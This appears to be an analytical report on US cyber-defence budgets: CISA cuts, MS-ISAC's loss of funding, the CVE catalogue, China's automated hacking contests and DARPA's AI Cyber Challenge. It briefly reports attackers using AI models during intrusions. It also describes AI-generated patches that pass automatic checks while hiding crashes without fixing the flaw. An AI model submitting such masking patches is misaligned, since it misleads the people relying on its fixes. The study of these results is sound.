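The figures probably differ because the documents use different baselines. When officials prepared the summary, Congress had not yet enacted a 2026 budget for the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, so they compared the request with the level set by the last temporary funding law. CyberScoop suggested this might explain the gap, but neither the department nor CISA immediately confirmed it.

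The figures support that explanation. If the temporary level was close to the 2025 budget of $2.87 billion, a cut of $707 million would leave $2.16 billion, which fits the "slightly more than $2 billion" in the budget's appendix. A cut of $386 million from about $2.55 billion, which is close to what Congress agreed for 2026, would leave about the same amount.

On this reading, about $268 million of the $707 million is the reduction Congress already agreed for 2026. The new cut from the agreed level would be roughly $440 million, or $386 million by the agency's own calculation. Adding the $707 million to the 2026 reduction would therefore count some of the money twice.

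According to Cybersecurity Dive, 301 of the CISA jobs marked for elimination were already vacant after layoffs and departures, and CISA had judged that none of these was critical to its mission. Eliminating these vacant posts lays off no one, but it prevents the agency from filling them again. Another 223 jobs belonged to a chemical plant inspection programme whose legal authority had lapsed.

Outsiders would notice the proposed cuts to programmes more easily. CISA runs penetration tests for infrastructure operators. The request would take $19.3 million from this work and could reduce the number of tests by 240, or about 60 per cent. These figures imply that CISA currently runs about 400 tests and would save about $80,000 for each one it cut. A small water utility might go without a test that a large power company could buy for itself.

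CISA would also lose $45 million for training and 71 field advisers who help local governments and utilities. Spending on CyberSentry, which places sensors on the networks of some infrastructure operators to detect intruders, would fall by 75 per cent. CISA says that better technology would let it run the programme for less, in which case protection would fall by less than spending.

Some parts of the agency would grow. The request adds $66 million for a programme that monitors federal networks, and 53 coordinators, 50 of them junior, to work with states and territories. Overall, the request would shift protection from private and local networks to federal ones.

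Very little of the proposed $386 million cut would fall on research. The closest thing to research is a centre that develops software to analyse risks shared by several industries, including risks from new technologies. It would lose $18.5 million, which is most of its budget but less than 5 per cent of the total cut.

### What Congress has decided

Budget requests can differ widely from the outcome. For 2026 the administration wanted to cut CISA's budget by 16 per cent, but a House subcommittee approved a cut of 4.6 per cent, MeriTalk reported. Negotiators from both chambers announced the $2.6 billion agreement in January. A dispute over immigration enforcement then held up the whole department's budget and caused a 75-day shutdown. The House passed the funding law on 30 April, seven months into the fiscal year, according to the budget blog fedbudgetguy.

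For 2027, the House committee's bill would give CISA $2.4 billion, again more than the president requested but less than the agency has now. That includes $31 million to hire people for critical jobs. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Republican 2027 Homeland Security Funding Bill Falls Short* (2026) describes the reduction as a cut of more than $250 million. In *Amodei Remarks at FY27 Homeland Security Bill Subcommittee Markup*, Mark Amodei defended it as removing duplicate contracts and positions.

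The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own homeland security bill on 12 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), as of 17 November the committee's chair had not announced whether or when it would debate its bills, and a temporary law that expires on 11 December was funding the government. Such laws normally keep spending close to the previous year's level.

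Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Geller (2026) reported in *What to expect from Democrats’ cybersecurity agenda in Congress* that experts expect them to scrutinise CISA more closely and revive cybersecurity grants for struggling local utilities. A larger budget is now more likely, but far from certain because the president can still veto a spending bill.

### Fewer staff than the budget suggests

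CISA's staff has shrunk much faster than its budget. At the hearing for its nominee on 19 November, senators heard that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Issue One had earlier cited reports that it lost a third of its staff. A loss of 1,000 would be 27 per cent of the 3,732 posts that the detailed budget request implies existed before the proposed cuts. Some of those posts were probably never filled, so the share of employees who left would be higher, and a third is plausible, if perhaps a little high.

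Congress did not ask for a reduction this large. In January 2026, lawmakers said they expected CISA to use some of its money to expand its workforce, according to Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026). An administration can therefore weaken an agency through layoffs and hiring limits even if its budget falls only modestly. More money would not have fixed this unless the administration had also been willing to hire.

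On 25 November the White House partly reversed course. MeriTalk (2026) reported that the White House said CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and would hire over 400 more in the coming months, and that the White House had waived the limits on the agency's hiring. It did not say how this would affect the agency's total staff.

With another 400 people, CISA would still be about 600 below its January 2025 level if the senators' figure already included the first 200, and about 400 below if it did not. The plan would therefore restore between 40 and 60 per cent of the loss, provided that nobody else left.

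The hiring drive is hard to reconcile with the budget request. The administration can add 600 people and still cut CISA to 2,865 posts only if the agency's staff was already well below that number. It may have been, since so many people had left, but then the number of posts in the budget is a poor guide to how many people work there.

### Less money for defence, more of it for AI

The Energy Department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response protects power grids and pipelines. Its budget fell from $200 million in 2025 to $190 million in 2026, and the administration wants to cut it by another 16 per cent, to about $160 million, MeriTalk reported.

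The same proposal would shift the office's research money from "more traditional cybersecurity R&D to focused research on AI dominance". Some of that money would go to AI-FORTS (Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems). Separate programmes for policy, preparedness and risk analysis would receive nothing.

The office's spending on AI research can rise even as its total research spending falls. In an invented example, the office cuts its research budget from $60 million to $50 million but raises the part for defensive AI from $15 million to $30 million. Funding for defensive AI research doubles, while funding for traditional research falls from $45 million to $20 million.

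Whether such a shift is wise depends on what the older research was for. A project on protecting 30-year-old control equipment may help a rural power company more than a new AI detector that the equipment cannot run. In this case, the administration wants to spend less on defence but give AI a larger share of the research, which counts against the claim that it is simply abandoning defensive AI research.

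The Cipher Brief's *America's Cyber Strategy Has a Budget Problem*, an opinion article by Jiwon Ma of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that the proposals also remove the offices that connect the federal government with states, companies and allies, and so weaken the decentralised defence that the administration says it wants. Funding for such offices is modest. This complaint is also about operations, and more AI research would not answer it.

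### Short compared with what?

A rise or fall in a budget does not prove that the new amount is enough or too little, because the old budget might have been too small or too large. People who say that governments underinvest usually compare spending with some other number, and their conclusion depends largely on which number they choose.

The National Security Commission on AI proposed doubling federal spending on AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to a target of $32 billion a year. That target was about ten times what the government actually spent on non-defence AI research in 2025. Congress did not follow the plan, which may please critics who fear faster AI development, since the plan covered AI research of every kind.

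In 2025 the economist Charles Jones asked how much a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. American officials commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American economic output per head. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5 per cent of output annually. After allowing for the possibility that spending might reduce the risk by less, Jones concluded that at least 1 per cent of output a year could be justified, even if people gave no weight to future generations.

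One per cent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, or roughly $900 per person. To justify that amount, a year's spending would have to reduce each person's risk of death by about 9 in 100,000. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the spending would have to remove nearly a hundredth of that risk each year. Someone who thinks the danger is real but nobody knows how to reduce it could accept all of Jones's reasoning and still favour spending very little.

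Jones's estimate is also about extinction rather than ransomware, and it doesn't show whether the money should go to research, operations or slowing AI down. But the method can be useful for smaller decisions. At $10 million per death prevented, the $386 million that CISA might lose would be worth restoring if it prevented 39 deaths a year, or an equivalent mixture of deaths and financial losses. That threshold is much easier to meet than Jones's, but nobody has measured whether CISA's threatened programmes meet it.

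In 2024 investors put about ten times as much into generative AI as the American government spent on non-defence AI research the next year. This gap is a reason to doubt that governments can match companies in building general-purpose models, but it is weaker evidence that defensive research is underfunded. The cost of defensive work, such as testing a patch on an infusion pump, does not rise in proportion to private investment in AI, although better models may find more flaws that need patches. Some of the private money also pays for security.

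Governments can spend heavily on AI for purposes other than defence against cyberattack. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is 19 times what the House committee would give CISA. Congress had not approved the money, and some of the computers might run defensive systems, but the request suggests that CISA's budget is small because of the government's priorities, not a lack of money.

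### Counting attack and defence papers

Another way to look for a shortage is to count published work. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang (2026) sorted the works cited in 16 reviews of parts of AI security according to their main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 works on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 further surveys that cited both kinds, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

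Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by more than two to one in security conferences and journals, but the numbers were nearly equal in AI conferences and journals. Zhang thinks incentives partly explain the imbalance. An attack paper succeeds if it breaks one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks without making the model much less useful.

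The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers, 1.24, is not a precise measure of the field because it depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review of attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on methods that can guarantee a model's resistance to certain attacks, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. If each paper counts once for every review that cites it, the ratio is 1.40. It drops to 1.10 without the first of these reviews and rises to 1.92 without the second. Attack papers stay ahead in each case.

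The count also covers only the security of AI systems against people who want to fool them, copy them or extract their training data. It leaves out other defensive AI, such as systems that find flaws in hospital software or screen DNA orders. Papers also cost different amounts, and attack research can help defenders by showing them what they need to defend against. Companies may keep their best defences private, which would make defence look scarcer than it is.

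Zhang nevertheless makes a reasonable case for better incentives, especially in areas where researchers have already mapped the main attacks. A public funder could pay for the long, unglamorous testing that a convincing defence needs. But Zhang concedes that in some areas the obstacle may be turning existing defences into something organisations can use. Research grants that only produced more papers would do little about that.

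## Whether adversaries gain when public defence shrinks

Budgets don't show what adversaries do when a government cuts spending on defence. The evidence differs for the three kinds of "strategic vacuum" (undefended targets, a lost technological lead and a role that others take over), and most of it concerns operations rather than research.

### Attackers improved for other reasons

Attackers have become more capable since the American cuts began in 2025. In The Cipher Brief's *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses*, Google's threat analysts describe hostile groups progressing over eight years from faking profile pictures to asking a chatbot for help during a break-in. Spies linked to China, already inside a victim's network, asked Google's Gemini how to record passwords on a program that manages servers. The Russian group APT28 used malware in Ukraine that queried an AI model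 for new commands as it ran, which made the malware harder for security software to recognise.

Google sells security products, but its analysts made fairly modest claims. They thought attackers could have done most of these things before, with more time or money, and they saw few signs of anyone using AI to find new flaws to attack. The Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is stronger evidence of a change, because an AI agent did most of the tactical work.

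The spies would have had the same tools even if CISA's budget had doubled, so this is not evidence that cuts caused the change. Cuts could have affected only how many of their targets the spies broke into.

Some of the most worrying intrusions also began too early for the cuts to explain them. At a conference in March 2026, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies said that China had placed malware in American rail, aviation and port networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Cyber Grants for States Are Authorized but Unfunded, Officials Say* (2026) reports that he criticised the government for omitting Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that spent years getting into American infrastructure, from its strategy documents. Microsoft had exposed that operation in May 2023, when CISA was still growing. A smaller CISA may still be slower to find and remove the intruders.

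Not every breakdown is an attack. In November 2026, a halt to flights, a worldwide Microsoft Outlook outage and problems at banks occurred within days of each other. Starks (2026) reports in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said his agency had found no sign of malicious cyber activity behind the halt to flights. No public evidence so far connects any of the three to cuts at CISA.

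### The states' threat-sharing centre

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) offers the best opportunity to measure the effect of a cut. For more than 20 years it gave state and local governments free warnings about attacks and told them what signs of intrusion to look for. The Department of Homeland Security stopped paying for it on 30 September 2025, and the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs it, began charging for membership.

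Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that membership fell from 18,574 organisations to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a loss of about 70 per cent. All 56 states and territories were members when the funding ended, but only 23 remained.

Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that the president and Congress "have done more to aid our enemies than they could have achieved themselves". He had campaigned to save the funding and was speaking as it expired, too soon for anyone to know the effects. *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, published by the centre's operator, the Center for Internet Security, calls the effect on its threat intelligence "minimal overall". The operator sells memberships, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Even if it is right about the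 quality of its warnings, a town that has left no longer receives them.

It is also unclear how much protection these services gave. Tennessee told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that organisations taking part in its state programme for three years improved their overall cybersecurity by 19.2 per cent. The programme's work included helping nearly 300 organisations join MS-ISAC. But a better security score doesn't necessarily mean fewer successful attacks. Organisations that stay in a voluntary programme for three years are also probably keener on security than most, and might have improved without it.

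Nobody appears to have published a comparison of attacks on the governments that left MS-ISAC with attacks on those that stayed.

### A study that could settle it

Counting attacks on the two groups would be misleading, because members left for different reasons. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and decided that membership was not worth the price. If it now suffers few attacks, that is weak evidence about how a town that left because it could not pay will fare. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. The same deficit may also have reduced the state's other spending on security.

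A better study would use the 15 states that by June had bought membership for all their local governments. Small towns in these states keep the service whether or not their own officials care about security. Researchers could match them with similar towns across the border, in states that left, and compare how much the rate of serious shutdowns changed in each group (a difference-in-differences design).

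For example, with made-up figures, serious shutdowns rise from 15 to 25 a year per 1,000 towns where the service ended, and from 15 to 20 where it continued. The estimated effect of losing the service is 5 of the 10 extra shutdowns, because the other 5 would have happened anyway. Someone who looked only at the towns that lost the service would blame the cut for all 10.

The study could not rely on MS-ISAC's own records of attacks. Towns that leave may also lose its sensors, so it would record fewer attacks on them just when they had become easier to attack. Insurance claims have a similar problem, because insurers consider membership when deciding whom to cover. A better measure would be the number of days that attacks force schools, courts or water companies to close, since the public usually notices closures.

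Thousands of local governments had neither paid nor cancelled by June 2026, and the centre had only recently begun to remove them, starting with some that made little use of it. A study that treated everyone as unprotected from October 2025 would therefore probably understate the cut's harm.

Researchers would also have to allow for other changes:

- Some states are building their own defences, including regional centres that detect and respond to attacks, according to Help Net Security's *US states step up cyber defenses to protect local communities* (2026).
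- New York introduced security rules for water systems in March 2026.
- Congress renewed a grant programme for state and local cybersecurity but had put no new money into it by May, as MeriTalk's *State Tech Officials Urge Congress To Renew Cybersecurity Grants* reports. States that had relied on it heavily may have lost two kinds of help at once.

Even a well-designed study might take years to produce an answer. With 3,000 towns in each group, the invented figures would mean 75 shutdowns a year in one group and 60 in the other, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15. With records from four years before the cut and four years after it, the expected gap would be 60, about twice the ordinary chance variation. The comparison would also miss some of the harm if the towns that stayed received poorer warnings because fewer members contributed data.

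A second cut might allow a quicker test, though of security weaknesses rather than attacks. McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that in August 2026 CISA ended six kinds of free security assessment for infrastructure operators, calling them redundant. It ended them for everyone, so no region can serve as a comparison. But if CISA kept a waiting list, researchers could compare operators assessed in July with those next in the queue, and see which had fixed more weaknesses a year later. If there was no difference, CISA was probably right that the assessments were redundant.

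None of these designs would work well for research. If the government cancels a project that would have produced a free flaw-finding tool, no hospital or utility gets the tool, so there is no group that has it to serve as a comparison. The loss would also begin years after the cut, when both attackers and defenders would have different technology.

### China's Robot Hacking Games

The most detailed case supporting the claim that rivals take the technological lead is a series of Chinese contests modelled on an American one, DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which held its final in Las Vegas in August 2016. Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today’s cybersecurity risks* describes how seven computer systems defended their own software and attacked their opponents' for nearly 12 hours without human help. They scored points for patching flaws, keeping their software running and proving that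 they could exploit a rival's flaws.

Mayhem, built by a team from Carnegie Mellon University, won. The next day it competed against 14 human teams and lost to all of them, though it led some of them during the first ten hours. *Robot Hacking Games*, a CSET study (Cary, 2021), reports that Xu Guibao, a Chinese government adviser, compared this to the victory of the AI system AlphaGo over a Go champion. In 2017 Xu urged China to develop "offensive and defensive robots" for computer networks faster.

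China held its first Robot Hacking Game in Wuhan in late 2017. As in DARPA's contest, teams had to automate finding, patching and exploiting software flaws. A Chinese military university won the contest, which had 22 teams. Three were from abroad, including one that had reached DARPA's final.

By September 2021 China had held at least seven of these competitions, or a dozen counting preliminary rounds. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, helped supervise the first three, together with the education ministry. The security ministry bureau responsible protects government networks but also has offices that take part in hacking operations, so Cary could not tell which purpose its supervision served. The army began running contests in 2019, and a laboratory belonging to its weapons-development department managed one in 2021.

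DARPA never planned a second Cyber Grand Challenge. It divided the work among smaller research programmes and held no other large public contest in this field until it started the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023. An opponent of cuts could say that the United States proved the technology was possible and then paused for seven years while China carried on. Cary was worried, and suggested that America might need to invest more, perhaps through new public competitions with larger prizes.

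A critic of defensive research could use the same history to argue that DARPA should have been more careful. Chinese officials had followed its contest since 2014 and copied much of the format. According to one person familiar with the first Chinese game, a team entered code that a participant in the American contest had published. Cary also cites a report that the Chinese government took tools from hacking competitions and used them for surveillance in Xinjiang, which suggests it might do the same with a good entry in a Robot Hacking Game.

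The timing weakens the first reading, because China was already interested while the American contest was under way. The pause therefore cannot have caused China's programme. At most it gave China time to catch up, and counting contests does not show whether it did. Cary found that nobody had yet built a reliable system covering all three tasks. Reliable details have since become harder to get. *Robot Hacking Games* (Schneier, 2022), an essay prompted by Cary's study, notes that the army presumably controls what becomes public.

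The second reading also doesn't show that secrecy would have worked. The team with the borrowed code lost. China gained more from seeing that the idea worked, and DARPA could hardly have hidden that while holding a public contest. AlphaGo also influenced Xu, as did WannaCry, which hit Chinese networks in 2017, so China might have started a similar programme anyway.

More recent evidence concerns human hackers. In *Capture the (red) flag*, Cary and Benincasa (2024) list 54 annual hacking contests in China and call the country's system of contests the most comprehensive in the world. Most hacking contests test human skill, so these help China train experts whether or not its automated tools work well. The United States could respond by holding more contests, but a bigger budget for AI research would not necessarily pay for them.

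### Who stepped in for the CVE catalogue

In April 2025 the US government nearly stopped paying for the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which CISA funds and MITRE runs. The programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number that security experts use to identify it. When a manufacturer announces a patch for a flaw, a hospital can search its equipment for that number and know it refers to the same flaw.

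On 15 April news spread that the contract would expire the next day and that the government seemed to have no plan to renew it. MITRE said that a lapse would stop new entries and eventually take the programme's website offline, although old records would remain available elsewhere. That evening CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it for 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*. Andersen later called the scare a "workflow issue" with paperwork and denied that the agency had ever intended to end the funding, CPO Magazine reported.

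Others had begun to prepare replacements within hours. Several members of the programme's board, who had spent the previous year planning the change, announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take it over. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering system, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep assigning them to flaws if the programme faltered.

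The European Union's vulnerability database was not a response to the scare, although CSO (2026), a trade publication, counts it among the plans that followed. The European Commission's *EU launches a European vulnerability database to boost its digital security* (2025) announced a working database on 13 May, only four weeks after the scare, and tied it to existing European law. A VulnCheck researcher told SecurityWeek that the EU had developed it in close coordination with the CVE programme and did not intend it as a replacement.

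The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has since taken a larger role in the programme too. It announced in *Stepping up our role in Vulnerability Management* that it would bring in and support other organisations that assign numbers to flaws, as bodies in Japan, Spain and Germany already did.

Allies, a nonprofit and a company came forward, not adversaries. The American government lost some influence, because European officials have reportedly discussed changing a law to refer to ENISA's numbers instead of CVE's. If that split the catalogue, a hospital might have to check two numbers for one flaw. A split would also make the world less dependent on a single American contract, and that dependence had been the weakness in April 2025.

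The programme never stopped, so this case cannot show what happens when such funding ends. In January 2026 its board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", and one board member told CSO that CISA now treated the catalogue as a protected part of its budget. But IT Brew's *The industry’s beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026) reports that an Intel security manager told a conference that spring that funding was still a large problem. Outsiders cannot easily check who is right, because the contract is secret.

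Demand on the CVE programme is growing. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports that the programme published more than 67,000 new entries between January and mid-September 2026, partly because AI models now find so many flaws. A budget that was large enough in 2025 might therefore be too small now, even without a cut.

Replacements have been harder to find for the local governments that lost MS-ISAC. SecureWorld's *Federal Support for MS-ISAC Ends as CISA Shifts Cybersecurity Model* (2025) reported that CISA had promised them more direct support, but the agency was itself losing staff. Eleven states had bought membership for their local governments by February 2026, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), and four more had done so by June. Some universities run clinics where students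 give local organisations free security help.

Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, doubts that this will be enough. In Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0*, he said that expecting a rural water utility to take on China's Ministry of State Security is "a fool's errand". The catalogue attracted replacements quickly because the whole security industry depends on it, whereas few outsiders depend on a small town's network.

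The federal government could restore the service fairly cheaply. MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program* reports that a bill from Senator Mark Warner would provide $50 million a year for free membership. That is about $2,700 a year for each organisation that belonged when the funding ended.

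## Whether defensive AI research helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing a tool that finds software flaws makes people safer only if defenders fix enough of the flaws it finds. How many they need to fix depends mostly on what attackers could have found without the tool.

### A break-even test

In this invented example, a government pays for a tool that finds 1,000 flaws in widely used software, then publishes the tool. Defenders write and install patches for a share p of the flaws. Attackers would have found a share q₀ of the flaws without the tool and find a share q with it.

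Without the tool, and assuming that nobody would have fixed any of the flaws, attackers have 1,000 × q₀ flaws to use. With it they have 1,000 × q × (1 − p), because they can use only the flaws that defenders leave open. Funding the tool therefore reduces the number of usable flaws only if

p > 1 − q₀/q

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, and attackers would have found 10 per cent of them on their own but can find 50 per cent with the tool. Defenders then have to fix more than 80 per cent to leave attackers with fewer usable flaws than they would have had without it. If defenders fix 700, attackers find half of the remaining 300, which gives them 150 usable flaws instead of 100. If defenders fix 900, attackers find only 50.

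| Attackers find without the tool | Attackers find with the tool | Defenders must fix more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

In the last row, attackers would get an equally good tool anyway, so any repair helps. Much of the disagreement about funding is over whether they would. A supporter who expects criminals to have such tools within months regardless and a critic who thinks the grant gives them the tool could reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed about everything else.

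The test favours the tool because it assumes that defenders would have fixed none of the flaws without it. If they would have fixed 20 per cent anyway, the threshold in the main example rises from 80 to 84 per cent.

The test also leaves out several factors. Developers keep adding new flaws, so a tool they can rerun every week is more useful than the example suggests. Defenders may detect and stop an attack even if the flaw is still open. Some flaws matter far more than others, and fixing the 700 worst could be better than fixing 900 trivial ones. Finally, the test does not account for how long repairs take.

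### Why the answer can change with the level of effort

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Earlier scholars often treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if it takes $3 million of attack to overcome $1 million of defence, it takes $6 million to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe let the ratio change with the amount the defender spends.

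Their simplest example is a border wall. If it covers only half the border, it does little good, because attackers can go around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall much more than twice as effective. They think something similar happened in 1940, when Germany invaded France through Belgium. France had not extended its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

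They expect software to follow a similar pattern. When both sides have found few flaws, more searching mostly helps attackers, who find flaws that defenders have missed. Once defenders have found nearly all the flaws, more searching leaves attackers with fewer and fewer to exploit. An article in War on the Rocks calls this "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

When both sides get better at finding flaws, attackers can gain at first and then lose. Suppose each side independently finds the same share of the flaws, and defenders fix all those they find. If each finds 10 per cent, attackers can use 9 per cent of the flaws (10 per cent of the 90 per cent that remain). If each finds 50 per cent, attackers can use 25 per cent. The share attackers can use falls to 9 per cent when each side finds 90 per cent, and to zero when each finds them all.

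A half-finished programme could therefore be worse than none, and a cut could help or harm depending on where it falls on this curve. But defenders gain the advantage only if the software has a limited number of flaws and stays the same. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that real systems keep changing as suppliers add functions and companies hire new people, and that repairs can introduce new flaws.

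### Searching faster and installing faster

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, give a further reason to doubt that defenders will run out of flaws to find. They model the number of new flaws a searcher finds each week as

R = C × t^(−α)

where t is the number of weeks spent searching, C is the starting rate and α shows how quickly the discoveries dry up. Earlier experiments put α between 2 and 4 for simple automatic fuzzers. For a crowd of people competing for rewards it was about 0.4.

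The total number of flaws found levels off when α is above 1 and keeps growing when α is below 1. With Lohn and Jackson's estimates, the formula predicts that a fuzzer will find a few dozen flaws in one program, nearly all in the first months, while the crowd will find roughly 100 in the first year and more than 400 in ten years. The true number must be finite, but Lohn and Jackson saw no sign that people were near the limit.

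They conclude that research should distinguish between speed and creativity in finding flaws. A fast searcher can clear out many flaws before a company releases its software. A more creative one keeps finding flaws for years and could leave defenders with more than they can manage. Consistent with this 2022 prediction, some maintainers have since asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

Lohn and Jackson's model of patching suggests that slow installation is the main problem. Developers had written 78 per cent of patches by the time the flaw became public, but users had installed only about half of the patches after 100 days, which corresponds to an average delay of 144 days. Writing every patch instantly would do little to shorten that delay. By the formula that gives the 144-day average, installing patches five times faster would cut the share of systems still unpatched after 100 days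 from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent.

CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary of the work, reports that installing patches five times faster would lower the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25 per cent. If AI instantly wrote both patches and exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack), 30 per cent more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without those technologies. The summary also reports that faster installation would reduce the number of exposed computers by 400 per cent, which cannot be literally true because a 100 per cent fall would leave none.

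The average delay also makes the break-even test harder to pass. Take the invented case in which defenders eventually fix 900 of the 1,000 flaws and attackers find half of the 1,000 as soon as the tool appears. Of the 500 flaws that attackers find, 50 stay open for good and 450 stay open for an average of 144 days. Without the tool, 100 would have stayed open for good. Measured by the total number of days that flaws are open, the tool leaves defenders worse off for about three and a half years and better off after that. Giving defenders the tool first or installing fixes faster would shorten this period.

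Lohn and Jackson say their results are too uncertain to treat as precise projections, and their data predate the current generation of AI. Their approach is still useful for comparing types of research. It favours work on installing patches over work on writing them.

Detection also works well in Lohn and Jackson's model of phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into letting them in. With ordinary messages, attackers had at best a 28 per cent chance of getting into an organisation without anyone raising the alarm. If AI wrote every message as well as a person who had researched the victim, their chance rose to 84 per cent. A detector that caught a quarter of those messages brought it back to 28 per cent. Lohn and Jackson admit that assuming such a detector may be optimistic, but it would give attackers little to reuse.

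### How DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge

The best evidence on what publicly funded research can achieve comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 with support from ARPA-H. At a hacking conference in August 2024, seven of the 42 teams that entered qualified for the final, and DARPA (2024) announced that each would receive $2 million. The final, held a year later, had prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

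The final tested whether a system could find and repair flaws in real software without human help. According to Zhang and colleagues, who include finalists and organisers, the systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credits. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 open-source projects, including software used in health care and critical infrastructure. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the AI models could not have seen them in training.

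In some tasks, the system had to search the whole program. In others, it had to check whether a recent code change was safe, as a developer might before accepting it.

DARPA was paying mainly for patches. Its scoring gave up to six points for a patch and up to two for a proof that a flaw was real. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and a team lost points if too many of its submissions were wrong.

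### What the systems found and fixed

DARPA reported that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). The semifinal figures were 37 and 25 per cent, although the tasks were different. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They patched 80 per cent of the flaws they found, almost exactly the threshold in the invented example.

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same software, as attackers could do with free programs, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The teams found 54, including 22 that fuzzing had missed. Attackers who fuzzed equally thoroughly would have found the other 32 without any new tool. Attackers who had the teams' systems could have found all 54, but patches existed for 43, leaving only 11 unpatched. In this case, defenders needed to fix more than about 41 per cent of the 54 flaws to leave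 attackers with fewer than 32, and they had patches for about 80 per cent.

This is close to the best case for defenders. It assumes that every patch works and that everyone installs it. It also relies on planted flaws that nobody had looked for, whereas volunteers and companies have fuzzed many popular open-source projects for years. The flaws that remain in those projects are harder to find with existing tools, so a new tool gives attackers flaws they would otherwise have missed. If fuzzing would have found only 10 per cent of the flaws, defenders would have to fix more than 90 per cent to leave attackers with fewer than they would have had without the new tool.

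The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, but they patched a smaller share of these than of the planted ones. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 real flaws and 11 patches. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches were for Java programs and none were for the six flaws in C, the language of much old software. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

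Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27 issues, some of which turned out not to be security problems. For instance, a system reported an error as a flaw, although the project tells its users to expect errors of that kind. Woeste, who works for the nonprofit that helped pass the findings to maintainers, suggests that future systems should check a project's documentation before reporting anything.

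### Patches that pass the tests and fail

A system can also submit a wrong patch. Zhang and colleagues found that 16 to 21 per cent of patches from the more accurate teams were wrong. Two simpler AI agents they tested did worse. Experts rejected 38 per cent of the patches from one agent that had passed every automatic check, and 46 per cent of those from the other.

Some of these patches hid the crash without fixing its cause. Others blocked one way to trigger the flaw but not the rest, or changed what the program did. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours.

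An error rate this high can reverse the result of the break-even test. In the invented example, suppose defenders install 900 patches and a fifth of them leave the flaw open. Defenders have then fixed only 720 flaws, and attackers have 140 to use, compared with 100 if nobody had funded the tool. The real effect would be smaller because not every wrong patch leaves a flaw open, but it is still a good reason to fund research on testing patches. One team had no wrong patches, perhaps because it spent five minutes attacking each patched program before submitting. It also submitted relatively few patches, so caution may partly explain its record.

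The contest also showed that success depends heavily on ordinary engineering. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80 per cent more points than the second-place team, largely because its system kept running for all six days. Two strong rivals performed worse after they received a very large program, which probably filled their disks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard methods could have reached the top three if it had worked reliably throughout.

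### What the contest cost

DARPA reported an average cost of $152 per completed task. A task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw was real, a judgment on someone else's report, or a combination of these. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, which implies about 2,400 completed tasks. That is far more than the number of flaws, so the average seems to include a lot of repeated work by different teams.

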